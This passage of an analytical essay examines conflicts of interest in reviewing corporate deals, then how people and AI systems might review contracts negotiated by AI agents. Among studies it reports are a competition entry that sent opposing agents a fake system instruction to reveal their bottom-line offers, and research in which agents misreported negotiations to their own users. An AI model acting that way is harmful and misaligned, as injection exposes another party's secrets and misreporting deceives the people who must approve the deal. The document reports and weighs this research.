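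There is better evidence that lenient review did damage. An earlier study by Restrepo compared deals before and after the 2001 ruling and found that tender offers began to pay less than mergers only after the ruling. Controlling shareholders also began to use tender offers more.

The table also shows that before 2005, tender offers needed the other shareholders' approval far more often than mergers did, yet paid less than half as much. So shareholder approval did not make up for the lack of a strict judge and a committee with a veto. Under *MFW*, companies got lenient review only if they kept a committee that could refuse the deal, which may be why premiums held up after 2013 but not after 2001.

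Subramanian thought both routes had costs for the economy as well as for shareholders. A tender offer lets a controlling shareholder use private knowledge against the other shareholders. Suppose a share is worth $14.29 but trades at $11 because only the controlling shareholder knows about a new contract. In private hands, the company would be run slightly worse and be worth $13.50 a share. The controlling shareholder can offer $12 and gain $1.50 a share, while the others lose $2.29. The deal happens even though it leaves them collectively 79 cents a share worse off.

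Some scholars replied that investors who expect a cheap buyout will pay less for the shares to begin with, so the loss happens only once and is then reflected in the price. Subramanian answered that the lower price does not stop deals like the one above and makes it harder for companies to raise money from minority investors.

Strict review can prevent good deals, because the committee may hold out for too much, or the expected lawsuits may cost more than the buyout would gain. Before 2005, buyers completed 73% of mergers and 88% of tender offers. Measured against the share price 30 days earlier, the average premiums were 46% and 19%. If shares fall back to their old price when a deal fails, the expected gains were:

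$$0.73 \times 46\% \approx 34\% \qquad\text{against}\qquad 0.88 \times 19\% \approx 17\%$$

Shareholders still did twice as well under strict review. The calculation leaves out deals that controlling shareholders never proposed, and nobody can count those.

### Directors whom the other shareholders can keep

David Murdock, whose forecasts deceived Dole's committee, had earlier worked with a senior executive to force an outside director to resign for opposing one of his proposals. Few controlling shareholders need to force directors out, because directors who want another term know that the controlling shareholder decides whether they get one.

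Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, argue that this dependence compromises even directors with a spotless record, because the director's seat is itself a tie to the controlling shareholder. Delaware judges have looked for additional ties, such as a consulting contract or a jointly owned aeroplane.

One proposed remedy is to let shareholders other than the controlling shareholder help choose a few directors, at least two but always fewer than half the board. These directors would judge deals in which the controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest, and would have no special role in the rest of the business. The law can give the other shareholders no say, a veto or the whole decision, and can set this separately for appointing, re-electing and removing a director. Several legal systems had already tried some combination of these rules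 by 2017.

| | Appointment | Re-election | Early removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual US rule | Controlling shareholder | Controlling shareholder | Controlling shareholder |
| United Kingdom | Both must agree | Both must agree | Controlling shareholder |
| Israel | Both must agree | Other shareholders | Both must agree |
| American Stock Exchange, 1976 to mid-1980s | Other shareholders | Other shareholders | Other shareholders |

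The British veto could be overridden. If the two groups disagreed, the company could hold a second vote 90 to 120 days later that needed only an ordinary majority, so a shareholder with 60% of the votes just had to wait. The American Stock Exchange's rule let public shareholders choose a quarter of the board at companies with two classes of shares. The rule lapsed long ago, but 26 Delaware companies, including the New York Times Company, still had a similar arrangement in 2012. Italy reserved at least one board seat for a candidate from a list that minority shareholders put forward.

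Bebchuk and Hamdani think shareholders need at least a veto, and probably more. Scattered investors know less about the candidates than the controlling shareholder does, and they rarely nominate anyone. Under a stronger version, the controlling shareholder and the other shareholders would both have to approve a director's first term, but only the other shareholders would decide whether the director stays.

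Directors who wanted another term would then have a reason to please the other shareholders. The controlling shareholder could still offer them a board seat at another of its companies, which is the kind of reward Lin counted.

Controlling shareholders object that such directors would interfere with running the business and spoil trust on the board. Bebchuk and Hamdani reply that the directors would be a minority with power over only a few decisions, and that a friendly board does little for investors when the chairman wants to buy them out at a low price. A large investor might also put a troublemaker on the board and demand a favour for removing him, but other investors would have to vote for him too, and the trouble would hurt them.

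The objection that shareholders won't bother is harder to dismiss. The article itself cites research by Hamdani and a co-author in which Israeli institutional investors did not vote on directors even when they could veto them. A 2013 study found that minority shareholders in Italy put forward a list in only 40% of elections. Bebchuk and Hamdani answer that a controlling shareholder must still consider that investors might act if the abuse is bad enough. American investors are also more active, and have advisers who tell them how to vote.

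The scholars' argument about incentives is convincing, but they don't measure deal prices in the countries that adopted the idea. Both also helped design Israel's rules. Delaware has since moved the other way, with a 2025 law that makes a director's independence harder to challenge.

### An expert who can publish a refusal

When an American bank refuses to call a deal fair, shareholders may never hear about it. Australian law requires a company that receives a takeover bid to obtain an independent expert's report when a conflict is most likely, that is, when the bidder already owns at least 30% of the company or the two share a director. The company publishes the report whether or not it is favourable.

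The expert is less independent than the name suggests, because the target's board normally chooses the expert and the target pays the fee. The expert judges both whether the offer is fair and whether it is reasonable. An offer below the value of the shares is not fair, but accepting it may still be reasonable, for instance if no better bid is likely. The worst verdict is "neither fair nor reasonable".

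Nguyen (2018), in *The Role of Independent Expert Reports in Australian M&A Market*, examined 2,888 deals from 1991 to 2013. An expert's worst verdict led bidders to raise the premium by 5%, other things being equal. If that means five percentage points, a $13 offer for a share that had traded at $10 would rise to $13.50. A "fair and reasonable" verdict raised a deal's likelihood of success by almost 6%. The worst verdict had no significant effect on that likelihood, perhaps because bidders often improved their offers after receiving it.

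An expert might criticize the same low offers that bidders already planned to raise, in which case the increase would be wrongly attributed to the expert's report. Nguyen tried to address this by comparing deals before and after the *Duke* case, an Australian court ruling that changed how much risk experts faced and how carefully they worked. The comparison is reasonable, though other aspects of takeovers may have changed around the same time.

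Targets with weak bargaining positions got a smaller increase after a bad report than strong ones did. Nguyen estimated each target's bargaining strength from the part of the first offer that the features of the company and the deal did not explain. This pattern would make sense if the report works by giving the board an argument, because an argument is more useful to a board that is in a position to refuse.

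Australian experts sometimes publicly find against offers, which none of the advisers behind the 59 SPAC opinions did. This does not prove that they are independent of the boards that hire them, because a board that dislikes its 30% shareholder would welcome a negative report on that shareholder's offer. A better test of independence is how often experts find against offers that the board supports.

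### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of these reforms stops the board from choosing and paying its own adviser. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which some firms no longer chose or paid their own pollution auditors.

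From 1996, Gujarat's dirtier factories had to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed certificates, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

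The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put them under new rules.

| | Ordinary audits | Audits under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, by lot |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers repeated a random 20% of readings |
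| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The engineers came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor. Late in the experiment, they also visited some plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors, to find out how accurate ordinary reports were. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and other particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where a plant could pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit.

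Under the new rules, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. The reduction in air pollution was too small to be statistically significant. The overall estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The worst polluters cut back most, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of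 the plants in the year before the experiment, so owners had reason to care what an honest report contained.

All the changes except the accuracy bonus began together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution at the affected plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began in the second year. That suggests the bonus helped, although the researchers had not assigned it at random. Higher pay alone is a poor explanation, because doing the work properly cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more and the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher.

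Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would keep winning business despite the checks. If nobody checked the audits, a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned. And if the fee did not cover the cost of the audit, even an auditor with no reason to please the plant would be tempted to skip the measurements.

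Gujarat began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also acted on the advice to set fees in advance.

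A decade later, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) copied only part of this in its national rules. The rules require random assignment but also allow audits that a company itself assigns, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict of interest when a company pays its auditor. It also reports that almost half the posts at the state pollution boards were vacant, so there may be nobody to act on an honest report.

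### What would work for a merger

Random assignment would be fairly easy to copy. A court or stock exchange could keep a list of qualified valuers and draw one whenever a controlling shareholder made an offer. The board then could not shop for a friendly opinion or dismiss a valuer who disagreed, and valuers would gain nothing from a reputation for getting deals done. The valuer might know less about the industry than a bank the board would have picked, and someone would have to check for ties to either side. The body that draws the name would also learn of the deal before it was public and could leak it, though companies already share their plans with banks and lawyers at that stage.

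A central fund could pay the valuer a fixed fee, perhaps from a levy on listed companies. I would not expect much from that change alone, and neither the Gujarat results nor the studies of contingent fees give a reason to expect more. Goldman received a flat fee at Southern Peru and still helped the committee persuade itself to make a terrible purchase.

The repeat checks are much harder to transfer to valuations. An engineer who returns to a chimney ten days later can compare a new measurement with the auditor's, but a second banker who values the same company only adds another opinion, which can differ widely from the first without either banker having made a mistake. Paying valuers for agreeing with the checker would teach them to guess what the checker thinks. The market provides a real test of a valuation only when the deal collapses for reasons unrelated to the company's value.

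Anyone checking a valuer's work on deals also has very little data. The engineers in Gujarat measured about seven pollutants at each plant, so they could soon tell a careless auditor from an unlucky one. Suppose a valuer reviews ten deals a year, two of them bad. A valuer who approves everything will approve both, but a careful one who lets through 30% of bad deals will also approve both 9% of the time. In most years, nobody will learn which two were bad.

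But many problems in merger reviews are matters of fact, such as Dole's two sets of forecasts or the mislabelled earnings figure at Rural/Metro. A checker who could demand both sides' documents could find these without knowing what either company was worth. The checker could also compare the bank's early assumptions with its final ones and ask why they changed after the parties agreed on a price.

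Checking one deal in five would probably be too little. Underpaying Dole's shareholders saved the buyer about $148 million. If a random check were the only way to be caught, a one-in-five chance would deter a buyer who cared only about money only if the penalty exceeded $740 million, five times the saving. The court's award only returned what the shareholders had lost. Gujarat sampled its readings because there were thousands, but Subramanian counted 128 freeze-outs of US companies in the four years to July 2005, about 32 a year, which is few enough to check them all.

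## People as reviewers of deals negotiated by AI agents

AI agents that negotiate and agree terms for a principal could make as many deals in a morning as there are freeze-outs of US companies in a year. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

Suppose a cooperative of 500 fruit growers lets an AI agent sell its crop. The agent negotiates a seven-year, 300-page supply contract with a food company's agent. Few growers will read the contract, for the same reason few of Trans Union's small shareholders studied the merger. The cooperative therefore pays a panel of three people to approve or refuse it. The panel is useful only if it can detect problems in the bargaining, many of which may not show in the contract.

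### How well the agents bargain

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the growers' case, in which AI agents held 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract that fixed a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, mid-range models in 0.6%, and the best models in none. A panel could catch this kind of mistake with simple arithmetic, but good agents now rarely make it.

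It is harder to spot a contract that is profitable for both sides but gives the other side most of the gain. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer got on average 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The best Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' best models. The split depended even more on how patient the prompt told each agent to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced.

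Suppose the growers would accept anything above $60 million over the seven years, and the buyer would pay up to $80 million. A selling agent that gets 60% of the $20 million gain, as OpenAI's did on average against their own copies, agrees to $72 million, while one that gets 27% agrees to $65.4 million. A panel that knew only the growers' costs would approve either contract, because nothing in the 300 pages reveals the buyer's limit, the model or its patience setting.

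Other tests suggest that even the lower figure may be optimistic. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, AI agents bought a product from an AI seller that always opened above the buyer's maximum price. Nearly all the deals closed, often at the worst price the buyer could accept. GPT-4.1 was careless in 95% of its negotiations. Three newer models bargained diligently in about 90% of theirs and still got poor prices. A panel that checked only for diligence would have approved most of those three models' deals.

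People would not necessarily have bargained better. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 negotiated with business students at the end of a negotiation course. It took 60.3% of the gain when they haggled over a property's price. When they negotiated a job offer with several terms, the students took 53.8%, not significantly more than half. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people and several language models achieved similar total gains in the same trading games. An agent can thus negotiate as well as a trained person and still do badly against another agent.

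The size of that mismatch can affect the price. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over the prices of real cars, electronics and houses. Sellers with a weaker agent than the buyer's earned up to 14% less than when both sides had the stronger agent, and buyers with a weaker agent paid about 2% more. The weakest buyer agents also went over budget in almost 12% of cases. Those models are old now, and the budget errors matter less than the gap between the two sides. Better models won't close that gap if the food company always has the best one.

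An agent can also fail before it starts haggling, by choosing the wrong buyer to negotiate with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered meals or hired contractors. The agents tended to take the first proposal they received, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better offer did. When agents saw 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain in one market fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A reviewer couldn't tell from the growers' contract whether their agent had compared ten buyers or signed with the first to answer.

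Buyers can also trick an agent. In the competition that MIT Sloan describes, agents following instructions written by people from over 40 countries held more than 180,000 negotiations. One successful entry sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers, down to the final one, and promised that it would not see the answer. If the food company's agent learned the growers' $60 million minimum this way, the contract would show only a low price.

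The competition also gave a reason to be wary of judging agents by how many deals they close. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, from an early analysis, that friendly agents did better overall because they reached agreement more often, but got less for themselves in the deals they reached. All the agents ran on one small model, GPT-4o-mini, so stronger models may behave differently.

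### Whether people notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the best evidence so far on whether people can tell that their agent did badly. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week without asking them to approve anything. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. This was one of four versions of the market that Anthropic ran. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5.

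People represented by the weaker model got worse prices. An Opus agent sold one broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. On average, an Opus agent got $2.68 more for an item as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20.

People barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the balanced point, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. They had also seen the results of all four markets when they ranked them, and the growers would never be able to make that comparison.

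The growers' panel should review the price more carefully than these employees, because its members are professionals and the contract is worth tens of millions. The employees had little reason to study a $3 difference on a second-hand toy, and may reasonably have cared more about getting the snowboard than about its price. But the panel would still need something to compare the price with, and the agent controls much of what its members see.

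Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 bargaining games with eight models. In some of the games, the agent served a user, played by another AI, who had to consent to the final deal but saw only what the agent reported. An AI judge found that agents misreported the negotiation to their own user in about 13% of these games. The rate was 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent urged its user to accept a deal, claiming that the seller would not lower its price, though the seller had never said so.

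At the average rate, about five of 40 contracts a year would come with a false or misleading report. With the best model, it would be one every two years. The real numbers could be higher, because most of the games had only one or two terms to misreport and the growers' contract has hundreds. Misreporting was also almost uncorrelated with how good the deal was, so a panel that caught a false statement would have reason to distrust the agent's report but would still not know whether to refuse the contract.

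Pan and colleagues also found that agents with an active user got 13.7% more on average, and that about half of this improvement remained when the user only took part in a conversation before the bargaining started. A user who answered every question with a version of "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing. The growers might therefore get more from telling the agent what they want at the start than from reviewing the deal it brings back. The panel could do both jobs, but people who helped set the terms may find it harder to reject them.

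### When the contract binds the growers

The panel also has to review the contract before it takes effect. Agency law complicates this, because an agent with authority binds the principal, including to the agent's mistakes. Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that courts widely treat the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the main summary of US agency law, as authoritative.

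An agent's authority covers what the principal said and what the agent reasonably understands the task to include. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 on an overnight delivery. If the agent picks a $95 service because it is more reliable than a $75 one, the principal will probably have to accept that. If the agent spends $150, the agent may owe the extra $50. Software has no money, so the growers would have to recover any loss from the company that supplied or ran the agent, and that company's standard contract may well exclude that liability.

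An agent without authority can still bind a principal if the principal's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. For example, a cooperative that had honoured its agent's last 20 contracts with a buyer without comment would struggle to argue that the agent had no authority to make the next one.

These rules were written for people, and the *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of its user, not as a legal agent. The growers can still be bound, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The cooperative should therefore give its agent no power to conclude a contract, and tell the buyer that nothing is final until the panel approves. Otherwise the panel may spend 45 hours reviewing a contract that already binds the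 growers.

Ratification lets a principal approve a deal that its agent had no authority to make. Suppose the cooperative had limited its agent to five-year contracts. It could still ratify the seven-year one, and the law would then treat the contract as authorised from the beginning. It could ratify expressly or by its conduct, for example by delivering fruit and keeping the payments. It must accept the whole contract, so it couldn't take the price and drop the last two years.

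Ratification generally binds only a principal who knew the material facts. If page 212 let the buyer cut the price by 15% whenever it found the fruit below standard, and the panel approved the contract after reading only an agent's summary that left this out, the cooperative could argue that it had never validly ratified the contract. It might lose, because the panel had all 300 pages, and a principal who approves a contract knowing that it hasn't read the whole thing may have accepted the risk. The argument is also unavailable if the agent stayed within its authority, or if the cooperative itself signed the contract, since someone who signs a contract can rarely escape it by saying they didn't read it.

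The panel's knowledge would usually count as the cooperative's. The law generally treats a principal as knowing what its agents learn in the course of their duties, if the information is material to those duties, and the panel's duty is to understand the contract. If one panellist read page 212 and never mentioned it, the cooperative would probably still count as having known what was on it. The main exception is for an agent who secretly works against the principal, such as a panellist the buyer is paying.

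It is less clear how to treat facts that only the AI agent had. Its logs would contain page 212, but it isn't a legal agent, so the law can't attribute its knowledge to anyone. Even if the negotiator were human, counting their knowledge would make the requirement meaningless, because someone who agrees to an unauthorised deal nearly always knows its terms.

A human agent must also tell the principal about facts that matter. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents can't yet fulfil this duty, and that it is hard to say who should answer for the failure when one company trains the model, another hosts it and a third builds the agent. The panel partly makes up for this failure, but once it has read everything and approved the deal, the growers lose most of their grounds for getting out of the contract, much as Envestnet's shareholders lost their suit because they had cast an informed vote.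 If a careful panel approves a bad deal, the growers can therefore be worse off legally than if they had no panel.

### Forty-five hours a contract

A person who reads 20 pages of contract an hour needs 15 hours for 300 pages, so the panel's workload is:

$$\frac{300}{20}\times 3 = 45\text{ hours a contract}\qquad\qquad 45 \times 40 = 1{,}800\text{ hours a year}$$

With 40 contracts a year, reviewing them is about one full-time job, split among three people. At $200 an hour, each review costs $9,000, or $18 a grower. For a contract worth around $70 million, a price increase of 0.1% would cover that nearly eight times over. For a $100,000 contract, the review would cost 9% of the value, which nobody would pay.

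The cost per contract is less of a problem than the number of contracts. An agent that can negotiate 40 can negotiate 400, and the cooperative may want it to, because shorter contracts with more buyers spread the risk. If the panel's hours don't grow, the reading gets thinner:

| Contracts a year | Hours needed to read them all | Pages of each contract a panellist can read in the existing hours |
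|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,800 | 300 |
| 120 | 5,400 | 100 |
| 400 | 18,000 | 30 |

Dividing the pages among the three panellists would cut a review from 45 hours to 15, but they could miss problems that arise from clauses in different parts of the contract. The price on page 12 may depend on a quality standard on page 212 and a right to inspect the fruit on page 260, so each panellist might find their own third harmless.

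The estimate also covers only the contract. The panel would have to read the record of the negotiation too, to find out whether the agent ignored a better buyer or revealed the growers' minimum. An AI agent's messages can all be kept, so the panel could have a fuller record than the judge in the Southern Peru case, who never saw many of the committee's minutes. The cooperative should insist on a complete log that the agent can't edit. The panel could start with the opening offers, the other buyers the agent contacted and every point at which it lowered its price, which might take a few more hours.

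### Who appoints the panel and what it earns

The agent's operator may offer to supply the panel as part of the service. This would be convenient, but it would bring back the problem of managers who choose their own bank. The operator wants its agent to look good, and each deal the panel refuses makes the agent look worse. The operator may also serve hundreds of cooperatives, so it would have far more panel seats to offer than any one of them. Panellists who wanted more work would have a reason to please the operator, as specialist directors do with the private-equity firms that appoint them before a bankruptcy.

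The growers could elect the panel or draw names by lot from a list of qualified people, as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors. Elections may not help much if hardly anyone votes. Growers don't need to pay as much attention if names are drawn by lot, but someone independent of the operator still has to choose who goes on the list.

Pay creates a further problem. If the panel earns $9,000 for every contract it approves and nothing for one it refuses, it has an incentive to approve. That incentive is stronger than a banker's in one respect. A bank that talks its client out of a poor offer may earn more from the next bidder, but a panel that sends a contract back must spend another 45 hours reading to earn the same $9,000.

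Paying $9,000 for every review, whatever the result, would remove the reward for approving but would still reward skimming. A panel that reads everything earns a combined $200 an hour. If the agent provides a 20-page summary and all three members read only that, they finish in three hours and earn a combined $3,000 an hour. Paying by the hour would instead reward slowness, though slow reviewers are probably less dangerous to the growers than reviewers who skim.

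Relying on the summary is the most tempting shortcut because the summary will usually be accurate. But three reviewers who all rely on it would be no better than one, because they would miss the same things when it is wrong, as with Dole's forecasts.

### Finding mistakes in an AI's analysis

Professionals do not reliably reject a confident but wrong analysis from an AI. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The numbers alone led to one answer, but details in the interview notes changed it. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI solved the problem, compared with 70% of those who could use GPT-4 and 60% of those who could use it and had been trained to do so.

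Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the most experienced rated 46% correctly and the least experienced 20%.

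Neither study involved contracts, and today's models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did. But as mistakes become rarer, each one could be more likely to get past the panel. A reviewer who finds an error in every third summary will keep checking, while one who has found none in the last 50 has little reason to open the contract.

Panellists might reduce this risk by reading the main clauses and writing down their own view of the price before they see the agent's summary. The summary could not then shape that view, and the panellists could look more closely wherever the two disagreed. This would take extra time, but only for the parts of the contract where most of the money is.

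The cooperative could also test the panel, which would be much easier than testing a bank. Nobody can create a merger with a known true value, but anyone can put a harmful clause into a contract or remove a better offer from a summary. Suppose the cooperative slipped four such fakes a year in among the 40 real contracts. A panel that let through 30% of bad contracts would miss all four only 0.8% of the time, while one that approved everything would always miss them:

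$$0.3^4 \approx 0.008 \qquad\qquad 1^4 = 1$$

The tests would add 180 hours of reading a year, or a tenth of the workload. The growers would have to keep the tests secret from the panel and the operator, and include subtle faults as well as obvious ones. A panel that caught four planted clauses could still miss a poor price, so one of the fakes should have a contract with no faulty clauses and a log showing that the agent rejected a higher offer.

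## AI systems as reviewers of deals

The growers' three panellists have time to review about 40 contracts a year. An AI reviewer, meaning an AI system that judges a deal it did not negotiate, could read all 300 pages of every contract even if the agent brought back 400 contracts. Two legal writers see independence as a bigger advantage than speed. They think an AI system could be more independent than any person because it has no friends to please and no career to protect.

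### The argument for an AI director

In *Artificial Fiduciaries*, Li proposes that AI systems serve as outside directors, with duties of care and loyalty modelled on those of human directors. Li argues that term limits, outside audits and fuller disclosure have not made directors independent. Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson had suggested that companies hire outside firms to do a board's work, but Li thinks human bias would limit those firms too.

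Li answers the objection that software can't be loyal to anyone by arguing that an AI director only has to decide as a loyal director would. The argument draws on the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's point about AI judges, that society needs compassionate judgment, which doesn't require a compassionate judge. The proposal is testable because people can measure an AI director's decisions. Li concedes that an AI system would lack social standing and handle hard ethical choices badly, and so wants AI directors to work alongside people. Li also warns of a "super director" that dominates the board's discussions.

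Resnick, in *The Independence Illusion*, goes further and argues that human boards can't be independent. Directors get their seats by being on good terms with the people they will monitor, and judges treat friendship inconsistently. Delaware's Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director who had a fifty-year friendship and financial ties with the interested party. Yet a friendship within the same social circle is not enough by itself to disqualify a director, and Block's purchase of Tidal from a friend of its chief executive survived a lawsuit. Some object that an AI system inherits its designers' biases. Resnick replies that the fair comparison is with human directors, and that engineers can test and correct software, which no one can do with a friendship.

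That reply is good, but Resnick's strongest argument against human directors also applies to AI systems. If directors depend on whoever selects them, it matters who selects the AI system. That person can also rewrite its instructions or replace it overnight. A human director in the same position could at least resign and publicly explain why.

### An AI system with a vote in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has already tried this by adding an AI system called SKAI to its board on September 26, 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced it as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, to analyse the fund's rules and its board's decisions since 2008. It first took part in a board meeting on October 17, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors*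 (2025).

SKAI has little formal power. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, four of them independent directors. SKAI is not one of the four, and only independent directors sit on the audit committee. The Kazakh government, the fund's sole shareholder, decides who joins the board, and the prime minister chairs it. If decisions need a simple majority, SKAI's vote can affect one only when the seven human members split four to three. *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a notice from the stock exchange KASE, lists "eight people" on the board, a total that is correct only if it includes SKAI.

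The regional news outlet Fergana asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt. SKAI could still be useful, since the board considered 79 matters in 2025 and help with the reading may matter more than an eighth vote. But SKAI is a poor example of an AI system without ties, because it runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies. When Kazakhtelecom's business comes before the board, SKAI votes on the company that hosts it. A human director who relied on Kazakhtelecom for an office would be expected to disclose that.

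Another concern is that SKAI learns what is normal from 17 years of a board's decisions, so it may treat the board's habits as the standard, including any habit of agreeing with the government.

### What Delaware allows

SKAI could not be a director in Delaware, because section 141(b) of the Delaware Code requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. The rule also excludes the firms that Bainbridge and Henderson proposed as directors. Since a special committee consists of directors, an AI system can't sit on one either, and its approval can't count towards the safe harbour in section 144.

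Li wants Delaware to change its rule that only people can be directors. Resnick thinks the rule looks like it protects a social elite, and says lawmakers should either revise it or admit that they don't want independent directors. A more ordinary reason for the rule is that a judge can question a person under oath and order them to pay if they were disloyal, but can't do either to software.

The Delaware Code allows a company's charter to give the board's powers to another "person or persons", and that passage doesn't include the word "natural". A company that operates an AI reviewer might fit this wording, though the AI system itself would not.

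An AI reviewer can still advise human directors, and then the question is whether section 141(e) protects directors who rely on it. Besides outside experts, the rule covers the company's records and information from its officers or employees, as Independent Sector (2016), an association of US charities, notes in a summary of Delaware law. The wording for experts, "any other person", does not settle whether an AI system can be one, so the answer may depend on who hands the directors the result:

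- **A firm sells the review and signs it.** The directors are relying on the firm, much as they would rely on an investment bank, so this is the safest arrangement.
- **An employee runs the AI reviewer and presents its findings.** The rule covers information from employees. But the Trans Union directors lost this protection because they had asked nothing about the finance chief's numbers, and an employee who only pasted in an AI system's answer might have little to tell directors who did ask.
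- **The directors type in the question themselves.** No person has presented anything to them, so they would have to argue that the answer is one of the company's records.

The growers face fewer obstacles because their reviewer doesn't need to be a director, and the cooperative can make the reviewer's approval a condition of signing.

### The provider's other customers

It is true that an AI reviewer won't be friends with the buyer's chief executive, but the food company may be a customer of the company that sells the reviewer. Suppose the cooperative pays a provider $50,000 a year for reviews, and the food company pays the same provider $20 million for other AI services. FINRA's rule for banks and brokers would require a bank with such a relationship to disclose it in a fairness opinion on a listed company, but the rule does not cover AI providers.

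An AI provider's interests affect its model's verdict less directly than a bank's interests affect its own. A banker knows which client is behind this year's bonus, but a model doesn't know who its provider's big customers are unless someone puts that into its training or instructions, which would leave evidence. Deliberate favouritism is possible, but the provider would be risking its whole business to please one customer.

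Ordinary sales pressure is more worrying because it can make reviewers lenient without anyone intending harm. The operator of the growers' negotiating agent wants deals to close, so if it chooses the reviewer, it will prefer one that seldom refuses, and so will every other operator. Although an AI reviewer has no career to protect, a provider whose product refuses many contracts will notice that it is losing sales and may make the product more lenient, perhaps sincerely believing it was too strict. Gujarat's pollution auditors faced the same pressure when factories chose them.

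The conflict of interest is clearest if one provider supplies both the negotiating agent and the reviewer. Whenever the reviewer rejected a deal, customers would see that the provider's own agent had negotiated a bad one.

### One filing, several readings

Whoever sets up the reviewer also tells it what role to take, and that can change its judgment. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) gave 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from large US companies to 12 models that anyone can download. Each model returned two scores from –1 (very bad prospects) to +1 (very good prospects). One score was supposed to be a neutral reading of the evidence, while the other could be adapted to the user.

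The researchers then told the models to act as different kinds of investor, such as a short seller, who profits when a share price falls. For the four roles they focused on, the neutral score moved by an average of 0.20, or a tenth of the scale's width. The average ranged from 0.02 for the steadiest model to 0.40 for the least steady, and larger models were not reliably steadier.

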